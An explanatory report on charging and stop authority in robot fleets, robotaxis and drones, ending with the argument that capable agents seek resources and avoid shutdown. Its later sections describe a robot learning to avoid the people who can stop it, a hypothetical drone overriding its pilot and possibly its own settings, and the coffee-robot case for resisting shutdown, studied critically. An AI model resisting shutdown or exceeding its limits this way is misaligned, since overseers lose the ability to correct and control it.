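After each transport job, the learned policies decided whether the robot should charge, and most of them could choose from eight target charge levels. When the battery was at 20 per cent or below, the software removed the option to skip charging, so no policy could learn to run the battery flat and the reward didn't need a penalty for doing so. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot, by contrast, sometimes should run its battery flat.

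The team tried four rewards:

- **Service time:** a penalty for the average time between an order's arrival and its completion.
- **Queue:** a penalty for the number of orders waiting.
- **Combined:** both penalties, plus a bonus for having robots free while orders were waiting.
- **Shaped:** the queue penalty, plus penalties for sending a robot to charge when every charger was busy, or when this left no robot free for waiting orders. It also gave a reward for charging when a charger was free and no orders were waiting. This policy could choose only a full charge or none, and it trained with the interruption rule switched on.

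The table gives the average service time in seconds for weeks that the learned policies had not trained on.

| Charging policy | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, combined reward | 589 | 582 |
| Learned, queue reward | 675 | 602 |
| Best rule with short and full charges | 702 | 685 |
| Best fixed target | 715 | 628 |
| Learned, shaped reward | 720 | 582 |
| Opportunity charging | 1,223 | 710 |
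| Learned, service-time reward | 4,898 | 5,027 |

Without interruption, the best learned policy was 16 per cent faster than the best fixed rule, but allowing interruption cut that lead to about 7 per cent. A warehouse could therefore get much of the benefit without machine learning by adding one line to its charging rules to allow interruption.

The reward that matched the warehouse's actual goal, a short service time, gave by far the worst result. One charging decision among thousands barely changes the average service time, so this reward probably gave the learning program little information about which decisions had helped. The rewards that worked better penalised things that changed sooner after a decision, such as the length of the queue.

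The shaped reward is the only one of the four that directly rewards charging, the kind of reward that Sutton and Barto advise against. Without the interruption rule, its robots had an average charge of 80 per cent, compared with 52 per cent under the best fixed rule, yet they took slightly longer to complete orders. Their longest queue reached 346 orders, above the limit of 330. This was partly because these robots could only charge fully, so the reward alone doesn't explain the result. Still, the fleet did less useful work with fuller batteries, and the interruption rule corrected this by taking robots off the charger.

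All these results come from a simulation in which batteries charge at a constant rate and never wear out. Battery wear is the main concern of Atik, Grosu and Brocanelli, in *Sustainability-aware Online Task and Charge Allocation for Autonomous Ground Robot Fleets*, a 2024 study of delivery robots. Their software gives each possible pairing of a robot and a job the score

score = value of the job − β × battery wear

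where β determines how much the owner cares about the battery. If the robot doesn't have enough charge for a job, the software rules out the pairing. It scores charging and staying idle as well, and then chooses the best combination for the fleet. In simulations based on a real robot, batteries lasted up to 20 per cent longer with little loss of revenue.

The objective here includes the robot's upkeep as a cost to the owner, whereas Wawerla and Vaughan's model leaves upkeep out of the objective. The software may turn down a job to spare a battery, and raising β makes it do so more often. It cannot choose to obtain more batteries or chargers, because its only options are the jobs, charging stations and idle periods on its list.

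### The Ocado fires

Good scheduling doesn't make a faulty charger safe. In February 2019, a fire destroyed the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England, where robots collected groceries from a large grid of storage crates. Ocado traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit that ignited a robot's plastic lid.

Another fire broke out in July 2021 at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado said three robots had collided on the grid, and it did not blame charging equipment. This fire did much less damage, and the warehouse was working again within days.

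Charging equipment started one of the two fires. A robot can follow every rule about when and where to charge and still catch fire if the charger is faulty, so fleets also need electrical protection, fire detection and materials that don't burn easily. The Erith fire resulted from a failure of traffic control, the other main job of the software that allocates chargers.

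## Charging, parking and safe stopping in autonomous vehicles

A robotaxi company has to divide trips and charging among its cars, much as fleet control does in a warehouse, but its cars wait, charge and break down on public streets. Software in each car drives it, while the company's dispatch system and staff can decide which cars take trips, which charge and where idle cars wait. When a car can't safely continue, it abandons its trip and stops. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash but can leave the car in other people's way, as happened with cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

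### What the car decides

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a vehicle must do in real time to drive in traffic. This includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, makes the same distinction and gives timescales of milliseconds for steering and braking, and seconds for manoeuvres such as overtaking.

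These laws therefore don't define the decision to go and charge as part of driving. They also don't specify which computer makes that decision, so a company could let each car pick its own charger. But a central dispatch system can compare every car's charge and position before choosing one.

In California, a remote assistant can advise a car that meets a situation it can't handle, give it a new goal, or tell it to make a safe stop. A remote driver there can also steer and brake. The EU's rules don't let the remote operator drive. In both places, a person working remotely can change where a car is going while the car controls how it gets there.

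Most electric cars can't plug themselves in, so they need people or machines at a depot to do it. Waymo's cars charge at two sites in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, and InsideEVs, an electric-car news site, reports that they are also cleaned there. Neighbours complain that they can hear workers talking, according to ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026).

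California holds the company responsible for this upkeep. Each company must submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. The part on fleet maintenance may describe how the company tracks damage, inspects cars and returns them to service.

### How much charge a trip needs

As an illustration, take a robotaxi with 75 kWh of usable battery capacity that uses 0.25 kWh per kilometre. The company wants it to keep a reserve of 15 per cent. A passenger asks for a 20 km trip, and the nearest depot is 12 km beyond the drop-off point. If the car is already at the pick-up point,

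charge needed = reserve + (trip + distance to depot) × energy per km ÷ capacity

= 15% + (20 + 12) × 0.25 ÷ 75 = 25.7%

Dispatch should therefore offer the trip only to a car with at least 26 per cent charge. The threshold is based on distance and includes the trip itself, so dispatch can apply it before the passenger gets in.

Suppose car A is at the pick-up point with 24 per cent charge, and car B is 4 km away with 60 per cent. B needs 27 per cent because of the extra distance, so dispatch gives B the trip and the passenger waits a little longer. Dispatch could still give A an 8 km trip that ends 10 km from the depot, since that needs only 21 per cent. Whether it should give A that trip or send it to charge depends on how many passengers are waiting and whether a charger is free.

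The reserve holds 11.25 kWh, enough for 45 km in normal conditions. If cold weather raises consumption to 0.35 kWh per kilometre, a car that accepted the trip at 26 per cent reaches the depot with about 11 per cent, having used part of its reserve. The car would also use part of its reserve if a passenger asked during the ride to go 10 km further, to a place 22 km from the depot, because it would return with less than 9 per cent. Dispatch then has to refuse the change, send a second car or knowingly use the reserve.

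### Where idle cars wait

Suppose the illustrative car's computers and heating draw 1.5 kW while it waits for its next passenger, using 2 per cent of the battery per hour. A return trip to a depot 12 km away uses 6 kWh, as much as four hours of waiting. A dispatch program that counted only energy would therefore leave the car on the street for any wait shorter than four hours. Another reason to leave it there would be that the next passenger was likely to be nearby.

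This calculation could fill residential kerbs with idle cars, because it ignores residents' loss of parking. Dispatch would then be seeking the space, using costs the company had chosen, while the car would only be looking for a space on its assigned street. A small kerb fee might change the result. At 20 cents per kWh, the energy for the return trip costs $1.20 and the energy for two hours of waiting costs 60 cents. A fee of more than 30 cents an hour would therefore make the depot cheaper for a two-hour wait, if depot parking is free and the company ignores wear on the car.

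Regulators can also ban autonomous vehicles from some streets. California bars driverless goods vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as hubs, charging stations and maintenance facilities. A truck may therefore use these roads to go directly to a charger, but not to drive around searching for one. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the restriction by the complexity of places such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones. The restriction doesn't apply to ordinary robotaxis.

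Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, emergency officials can temporarily keep robotaxis out of an area by sending the company a message that marks it out. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, and since 1 July 2026 companies have had to certify that they can do this. If the area includes a depot, any car on its way there also needs enough charge in reserve to reach another.

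### Stopping when a trip can't go on

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle brings itself to when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the engineering body SAE International's standard for classifying driving automation into levels. California's rules define it similarly but also include trips that "should not" continue.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is stronger than the requirement. In January, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from the British standards body, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The June version requires only a stable stop made to reduce the risk.

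Under California's rules, the driving system performs a "fallback" when something the car needs to drive reliably fails, or when the car leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions its designers built it for. The fallback ends with the car stopped. For example, a car that runs into fog too thick for its sensors might slow down, pull onto the shoulder and stay there.

The definition of the fallback doesn't mention a low battery. A company could treat a low battery as a failure or make a minimum charge one of the conditions for driving. Either way, the car has to act while it still has enough energy to get out of traffic, because once the battery is empty, the car can only stop where it is.

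Notomista and Egerstedt's robot leaves its task to recharge and can then resume it, whereas a car in a minimal risk condition gives up both its trip and its mobility, and may need people to recover it. Its designers have put the safety of passengers and other road users ahead of keeping the car in service. This priority is a much stricter limit than a battery reserve, and it counteracts any tendency of the car to keep itself running.

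The rules are looser about where the car should stop. California asks companies to explain how a failing vehicle would move a safe distance from the active travel lanes, but only "to the extent practicable". Under proposed guidance for new United Nations rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible results include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. A car that reaches a parking spot might inconvenience nobody, but one that stops in its lane could block everyone behind it.

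Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022) distinguishes two meanings that explain some of this looseness. The "attainable" condition is the best the car can reach given all its limitations, including those of its driving system. The "expected" condition is what it should reach regardless of the driving system's limitations. Suppose a road has an empty shoulder, but the car's software can't plan a move onto it. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, while the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016 uses the attainable meaning, so a less capable driving system has an easier standard to meet.

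In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has argued for four years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for these stops. A car that stops in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 rather than level 4. Level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over, so that label would fit poorly on a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

### The UN rules

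The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how to bring it into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, will let countries recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

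According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, a driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The rules also use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a more accurate name for a stop that only has to reduce risk. Regulators will judge systems mainly by their safety cases and road records, and less by tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

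In April 2026, SAE pointed out a gap in the draft's reporting rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. A car that stopped across a fire station's exit might therefore never appear in records of how these cars perform on the road.

Someone also has to move a stopped car. EU rules allow a remote operator to request that a stationary vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, if it is safe. In California, remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

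### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, about a third of San Francisco lost power, and many of its traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars stalled in junctions and blocked main roads, and at least one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Waymo had suspended its service by shortly after 7 p.m., and its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

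Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

A backlog like this can grow quickly even when there are only slightly too few staff. Suppose ten assistants take 30 seconds over each request, and so answer 20 a minute between them. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes. Cars usually need help for mostly unrelated reasons, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at the same time.

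Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith suggested three possible causes. The cars might have lost contact with the assistants, they might have rejected everything the assistants proposed, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting requests. Waymo's explanation mostly supports the third. Lost contact may also have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks.

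Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck in front of car B, helping B first achieves nothing, so staff would have to clear the cars in an order that depends on their positions. A system that treats each car as a separate problem can't work out that order. Open-RMF's parking spots solve a similar problem in warehouses by giving every robot somewhere to get out of the way, but a city can't set aside a space for every robotaxi.

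Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo still said it would update its fleet's software, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Both responses make sense, because asking for help is a cautious choice for one car at one junction but becomes a hazard if the company can't answer hundreds of cars at once.

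The cars took up road space as a side effect of waiting for a person to respond, not because they were seeking it. The company decided how many people would answer, how the queue worked and when to suspend the service, so the failure was mostly in limits the company controlled.

California's new rules require companies to explain what happens if a car loses its communication link and to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The time limit doesn't cover requests from cars, so a car could still wait several minutes for permission to cross a junction.

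The rules also require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a car stops in a travel lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. On a plain reading, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while waiting for an answer and then drives off doesn't count. Police can still respond to some of these stops. Since July 2026, officers who see an alleged traffic violation have been able to send the company a notice, and the company has 72 hours to reply, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

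### Charging at night in Santa Monica

Waymo's charging in Santa Monica caused trouble even though it worked as planned. As many as 56 cars reportedly charge at the two sites, at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, which used to run all night. InsideEVs reports that neighbours complained of flashing lights, traffic, cleaning, noise from the charging equipment and constant beeping from reversing cars.

In November 2025, Santa Monica's city council voted unanimously to order Voltera, the company that runs Waymo's chargers there, to stop work between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. (Ferris, 2026, *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*). Waymo sued, denying that the sites were a public nuisance and saying that the restriction would cause it irreparable harm. The city also went to court.

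According to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, Waymo says it hired more staff, put up light and noise barriers, updated its software to lower the noise and changed how the cars behave. The city says it proposed changes short of a shutdown that Waymo refused to make. The Independent reports that the city knew the chargers would run around the clock when it approved the permits, which helps explain why the company chose the site.

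On 27 July 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court banned operations at both sites between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. It found that the city would probably win its nuisance claim, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court Grants City's Request for Preliminary Injunction Pausing Overnight Operations* (2026). The court also decided that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo.

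The ban covered seven hours a day, or 29 per cent of the time the chargers could run. It could also affect which cars take trips. In the illustrative case above, if the depot 12 km from the drop-off point closed for the night and the next one were 30 km away, the charge needed for the same trip would rise from 26 to 32 per cent. Dispatch would then have to send more cars to charge before the evening's last rides.

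In this case, the company was seeking the resources, electricity and somewhere to charge its cars. It chose sites close to its passengers and wanted to use them all night. Dispatch software may have chosen which cars went there and when, but no car had to find the sites or insist on using them. Sending every car to an approved depot restricts the cars tightly, but it also concentrates their noise and lights beside the same few homes.

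The people next door had no say in that bound, so they had to go through the city and the courts to change it. The ban came eight months after the council's vote. Eighteen days later, on 14 August, an appeal court suspended the ban while considering Waymo's request for a longer pause. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal Temporarily Stays Waymo Injunction* (2026) notes that the lower court's findings still stood, but the cars could charge all night again.

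## Operator stops, and cases where the battery overrules the operator

People need to be able to stop a robot even when it is on its way to charge. In factories and warehouses, engineers rank what can control a robot's movement, with stops at the top and the battery near the bottom. Many drones follow a different order because they fall if the battery runs out. When the charge gets low enough, they fly home or land even if the pilot wants to carry on.

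### Five levels of authority

Industrial mobile robots usually follow the order in this table. Each level overrides the ones below it.

| Level | Example | When the robot can move again |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A worker presses the red button | After someone releases the button and restarts the robot |
| Protective stop | A laser scanner detects a person in the way | Often as soon as the way is clear |
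| Operator command | Fleet control tells the robot to wait | When a new command arrives |
| Energy rule | The charge falls below the recharge threshold | When the battery has enough charge |
| Task | The robot delivers a pallet | No stop involved |

Suppose a driverless truck is carrying a pallet when its charge falls below the threshold. The energy rule would send it to the charger, but the operator tells it to deliver the pallet first, so it carries on. If someone steps in front of it, the scanner stops it regardless of the operator's orders. If a worker then presses the emergency stop, the truck stays where it is even after the path is clear.

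VDA 5050 fits this order, but Notomista and Egerstedt's controller does not, because it puts the energy limits above any movement command.

Stopping is a good default for a truck because a stationary truck rarely hurts anyone. However, an emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors and leaves the electronics on, so the battery keeps draining and may run flat if nobody restarts the truck. Engineers accept this because a flat battery is much less serious than an injury.

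### How an emergency stop works

In a typical design, current flowing through the stop button holds a relay closed, which lets power reach the motors. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, so the relay opens, the motors lose power and springs apply the brakes. A cut wire stops the robot in the same way instead of disabling the button. Designers often use two of these circuits in case the contacts in one relay weld shut. If a sudden stop could tip the load, a safety controller can brake the robot first and cut the power a moment later.

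The stop does not depend on the software that plans the robot's route. It cuts power to the motors, so it works even if the planner has crashed or has calculated that the robot should keep going.

A remote stop is harder to build because the signal has to travel by radio. *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a paper from HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, recommends special safety protocols for these signals. If the connection becomes unreliable, the system must automatically switch to a safe mode, which usually means shutting down at least part of the system. A bad network can therefore stop a large fleet.

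HMS Networks also distinguishes a fast safety circuit on the vehicle, used for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, from a slower external one that can take several hundred milliseconds. For example, a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, before it starts to brake. That delay may be acceptable when a supervisor stops the truck from another room, but it is too long when a person has just stepped out from behind a shelf.

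### Why the planner has no reason to resist

A separate circuit is easier to rely on if the planner can't score higher by interfering with it. For example, a delivery robot can be modelled as a Markov decision process in which the actions are drive, wait, load, unload and dock, and each delivery earns a reward of 1. This model doesn't include the stop button, so a plan gets the same score whether or not the button works, and the planner can't raise that score by keeping people away from the button.

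Adding the stop to the model doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose that at every step, someone permanently stops the robot with probability *q*, whatever it does. A reward one step away is then worth γ(1 − q) times as much as a reward now, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and *q* at 0.01, the effective discount factor is about 0.98. The robot has slightly less reason to give up reward now for more later, for example by recharging, but it still has no action that makes a stop less likely.

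The problem arises when the robot's actions do affect the chance of a stop. Suppose a robot can take a 60-second route through a packing area or an 80-second route around it, and someone stops it for two minutes on a quarter of its trips through the area. If the robot learns the average time for each route, it will find that the shorter one takes 60 + 0.25 × 120 = 90 seconds and start going around. It then avoids the people who can stop it, even though it has never disobeyed a stop.

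This can happen even if the robot's objective doesn't mention stops, because the delays increase the travel times its planner uses. A designer can prevent it by leaving the time spent stopped out of the data. The robot then compares 60 seconds with 80 and goes back to the short route. If the packers were stopping the robot because it was in their way, the detour is what they wanted. Even then, the designer should close the route, so that the robot doesn't learn to avoid stops in general.

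### What EU law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets legal requirements for much of this. According to the text consolidated on 29 May 2026, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. HMS Networks gives the date as 14 January, but a correction to the law has since changed it. The regulation covers warehouse robots. It excludes cars approved under EU vehicle rules and household appliances covered by EU electrical or radio equipment rules, so it doesn't apply to robotaxis or most robot vacuums.

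Under the safety requirements in Annex III, a machine's stop control must take priority over its start controls, and its emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop may allow the machine to be restarted but must not restart it. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this is safe, so a truck can drive on after a protective stop.

Annex III exempts the "travelling function" of mobile machinery, including mobile robots, from its section on stop controls, which covers the emergency stop, and sets separate rules for driving. An autonomous machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both. Driving is still subject to the more general rule that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.

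Section 3.2.4 deals with the "supervisory function", which lets a person monitor an autonomous mobile machine remotely. Where this function is relevant, the machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen needs attention. The function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, so the supervisor can't use it to give the machine a new job.

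The supervisor may take these actions only when they can see the area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, this rule would prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine remotely when a protective device has failed, which is when they might most need to. The problem is less serious because protective devices are separately required to give a stop command when they are no longer fully effective.

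The supervisor doesn't have complete authority over the machine either. The machine's control system must carry out its own safety functions even when it receives a remote order, so the protective stop takes priority over the operator's command, as in the table.

The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn ("self-evolving behaviour"). Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The machines must record data on safety-related decisions made by software and keep it for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

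A robot that learned to look for sockets in the office next door would break the rule on movement space. But the law is meant to prevent injury and damage to health, so it barely covers a robot that learns to occupy the best charger in its own warehouse. The owner would have to deal with that through fleet control.

Section 3.5.1 requires manufacturers to prevent a robot from hitting people or other machines when it drives itself to a charging station. They must also prevent electrical hazards and fit an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery. The section sets no battery threshold for charging and does not exempt a robot with a low battery from stop commands, so the law treats a trip to the charger like any other trip.

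ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires trucks to have an emergency stop and to detect people in their path. The detection system must reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard is voluntary, but following standards like this helps manufacturers show they have met the legal requirements.

### Drones that land against the pilot's wishes

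A drone uses energy to hover, so a pilot who tells it to stop in the air leaves it less time to land. Manufacturers therefore often program drones to override the pilot when the battery is low, in stages that are increasingly hard for the pilot to refuse.

The *Matrice 4 Series User Manual* from the Chinese drone maker DJI (2025) describes two stages in the drone's response to a low battery. When the battery has only enough charge to get the drone home, the pilot sees a warning and a countdown, and the drone flies home unless the pilot cancels. If the pilot cancels and keeps flying, the second stage begins when the drone has only enough charge to descend from its current height. The drone then starts to land, and the pilot can't cancel the landing.

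The pilot can still steer the drone sideways and change how fast it descends. Suppose a drone begins to land from 60 metres above a harbour, 300 metres from shore. If it descends at 3 metres per second while flying towards shore at 10 metres per second, it reaches the water after 20 seconds, 100 metres from shore. If the pilot slows the descent to 2 metres per second, the drone stays up for 30 seconds and reaches land. But this uses ten more seconds of battery, and DJI warns that the drone will crash if the pilot keeps pushing the throttle up until the battery runs out.

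The pilot has more control with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists and companies install on their own aircraft. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* explains that the failsafe can trigger when the voltage stays below a set level, 10.5 volts by default, for more than 10 seconds. It can also trigger when the remaining capacity falls below a level the user chooses, for which ArduPilot suggests 20 per cent. The user also chooses the response, such as returning, landing or doing nothing. ArduPilot recommends returning to the launch point, or landing if the drone doesn't know its position well enough to return.

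A pilot can take back control at any time by switching to another flight mode. The failsafe will not trigger again unless the user has set a second, lower battery level. A reasonable setup has the aircraft return at the first level and land at the second. With only one level, a pilot who overrides the failsafe can fly until the battery is empty.

PX4, another open-source autopilot, has three battery levels in its most common setup. In version 1.17, the drone warns the pilot at the highest level, returns at the middle one and lands immediately at the lowest, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. Before most failsafe actions, it holds its position for a few seconds to give the pilot time to notice and intervene. In most cases the pilot can override the action by changing modes, but moving the control sticks during the hold isn't enough. If two failsafes trigger at once, the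 drone takes the more severe action, so landing takes precedence over returning.

PX4 can also send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return and land, plus a safety margin. For example, a drone might fly at 10 metres per second and need 50 seconds to descend and land. With a margin of 10 per cent plus one minute, it should turn back from 1,500 metres away when it has 280 seconds of flight left. From 300 metres away, it can wait until it has 148 seconds left.

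According to the documentation for PX4's next version, this return doesn't cancel itself if the estimate improves on the way back, and it silently fails to trigger if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time. Someone who forgets to enter the battery's capacity may therefore believe they have this protection when they don't, though the fixed battery levels still apply.

Companies set different battery thresholds for their aircraft. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, had its drones return at 30 per cent and land on the spot at 11 per cent. If the company's onboard software lost contact with the flight controller, the drone fell back on PX4's own failsafes. The drone maker DeltaQuad sets its warning at 15 per cent, and its *Low Battery Failsafe Trigger* recommends that customers not change the settings.

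### Whom the override protects

The landing mainly protects people on the ground. A drone that comes down under power is less dangerous than one that falls, and the pilot may be able to steer it away from a crowd. The owner also has a better chance of getting the drone back, although it may land in water.

The PX4 drone autopilot ranks its failsafe actions by severity, from a warning, through holding position, returning and landing, to stopping the motors and "flight termination", which can release a parachute. The last two may destroy the drone, so they would make little sense if the aim were to save it. A pilot can also have a kill switch that stops the motors immediately. The operator may therefore still have a stop that overrides the battery rule, but using it in the air means crashing the drone, whereas a robotaxi in a minimal risk condition can usually just stand still.

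The battery rule also protects against failures on the operator's side. DJI's Dock 3 is a charging station from which drones can fly without a pilot on site. According to its flight manual (DJI, 2025), if the control software crashes but the radio link still works, the drone continues its job until the low battery sends it home. Without the battery rule, it might keep working until it ran out of power and fell.

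Pressing the emergency stop on a drone's dock makes the dock safe, but a drone in the air still has to land somewhere. If someone presses the button while the drone is trying to land on the dock, the drone flies to an alternate site that the installers chose in advance. If they didn't choose one, it hovers until the battery gets too low and then comes down, which could damage both the drone and the dock.

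A failsafe can also make things worse. In *GCS Failsafe preventing emergency copter landing*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a user describes a drone that is nearly a kilometre from home with a failing battery and about a minute left to land. The pilot orders it to land, but just above the ground it loses its link to the control station. The failsafe for a lost link then makes the drone climb and head for home. The pilot orders it to land again and the same thing happens, until the battery runs out and the drone crashes.

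In this scenario, each rule is sensible by itself, but the return rule applies even when the battery is failing. ArduPilot has an option that makes a drone continue landing whatever failsafe is triggered, which should prevent the loop if the owner has switched it on beforehand. Open-RMF's charging rules had a similar problem, because a safety margin worked for idle robots but didn't apply to busy ones.

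### Fixed overrides and ones an agent works out

When a drone lands against the pilot's wishes, it is following a rule that its manufacturer or owner set earlier, having decided that below a certain charge, landing matters more than what the pilot wants at the time. The pilot can read the rule before taking off, and an app can display the charge that a DJI drone calculates it needs to get home. Someone with the right access can often change the rule. According to DJI's *How to disable the low battery return home feature*, a developer can switch off the low-battery return with a single software command.

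An agent could also work out an override for itself. Suppose that, on one flight, two survey drones both land after the pilot has ordered them to keep hovering. The first lands because its battery has fallen to the landing level given in the manual. The second lands because its general planner, whose goal is to take as many photographs as possible, has calculated that it will take more if it lands, recharges and goes out again.

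On the next flight, the first drone will land at the same battery level whatever the photographs are worth, but the second might keep flying below that level if the last few photographs were valuable enough. Even with a full battery, the second drone might refuse an order to come home, because that would mean fewer photographs. The owner could stop the first drone from landing early by deleting its battery rule, but the second has no such rule to delete.

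PX4 calculates when to turn back, and DJI's drones plan their own routes home, so calculation alone doesn't set the second drone apart. In both systems, people chose the condition and the response, and the software works out only the details. A drone that learned to estimate its flight time from past flights would be a less clear case. It would still respond by going home, but the point at which it turned back could change in ways that no manual listed.

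The second drone's planner also chooses the response from the actions available to it. If those included ignoring the radio or changing its own settings, the pilot couldn't learn from the manual which orders the drone would obey. Researchers use shutdown tests on language models to look for overrides like this, which nobody programmed as a rule.

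## The argument that capable agents will seek resources

The imaginary drone in the last section disobeyed its pilot to recharge and take more photographs. Some AI researchers expect similar behaviour from almost any sufficiently capable agent, a view known as the thesis of convergent resource acquisition. Two mathematical models support parts of the argument for this thesis, but both assume an agent that always finds the best plan. Critics reply that a resource can be useful to an agent and still not be worth the effort of acquiring.

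### From a harmless goal to a search for resources

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm, and expected advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive is therefore a default that a careful designer might be able to remove.

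In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. Bostrom's list of these includes survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could use any amount of matter to build more computers.

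The best-known example about survival comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats it. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to stop people from doing that, even if its designers never gave it a goal of staying on.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

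1. The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to achieve it best.
2. More resources would help it achieve almost any final goal.
3. It can find ways to get more resources that cost it less than they are worth.
4. So it will try to get more resources.
5. It is capable enough to succeed even if people object.
6. Its goal gives too little weight to what those people would lose.
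7. So it will take resources that people need.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue most convincingly that resources are useful. They pay less attention to what an agent would have to give up to get them, and Bostrom's definition of convergence moves directly from what would help an agent to what it is likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent might also seek some extra power without seeking enough to disempower humanity, so the claim that agents will seek that much power needs a separate argument.

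*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly corrects the argument about survival. It gives the agent several goals instead of one, because such an agent has to balance staying on against its other goals.

### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to state the argument mathematically. They took a Markov decision process without specifying its reward function and asked which actions would be best under most possible reward functions.

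Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in room A, B or C. If each of these four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, there is a three in four chance that staying on is optimal.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by swapping rewards between states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The theorem guarantees that, for any set of rewards, at least as many orders favour avoiding shutdown as choosing it.

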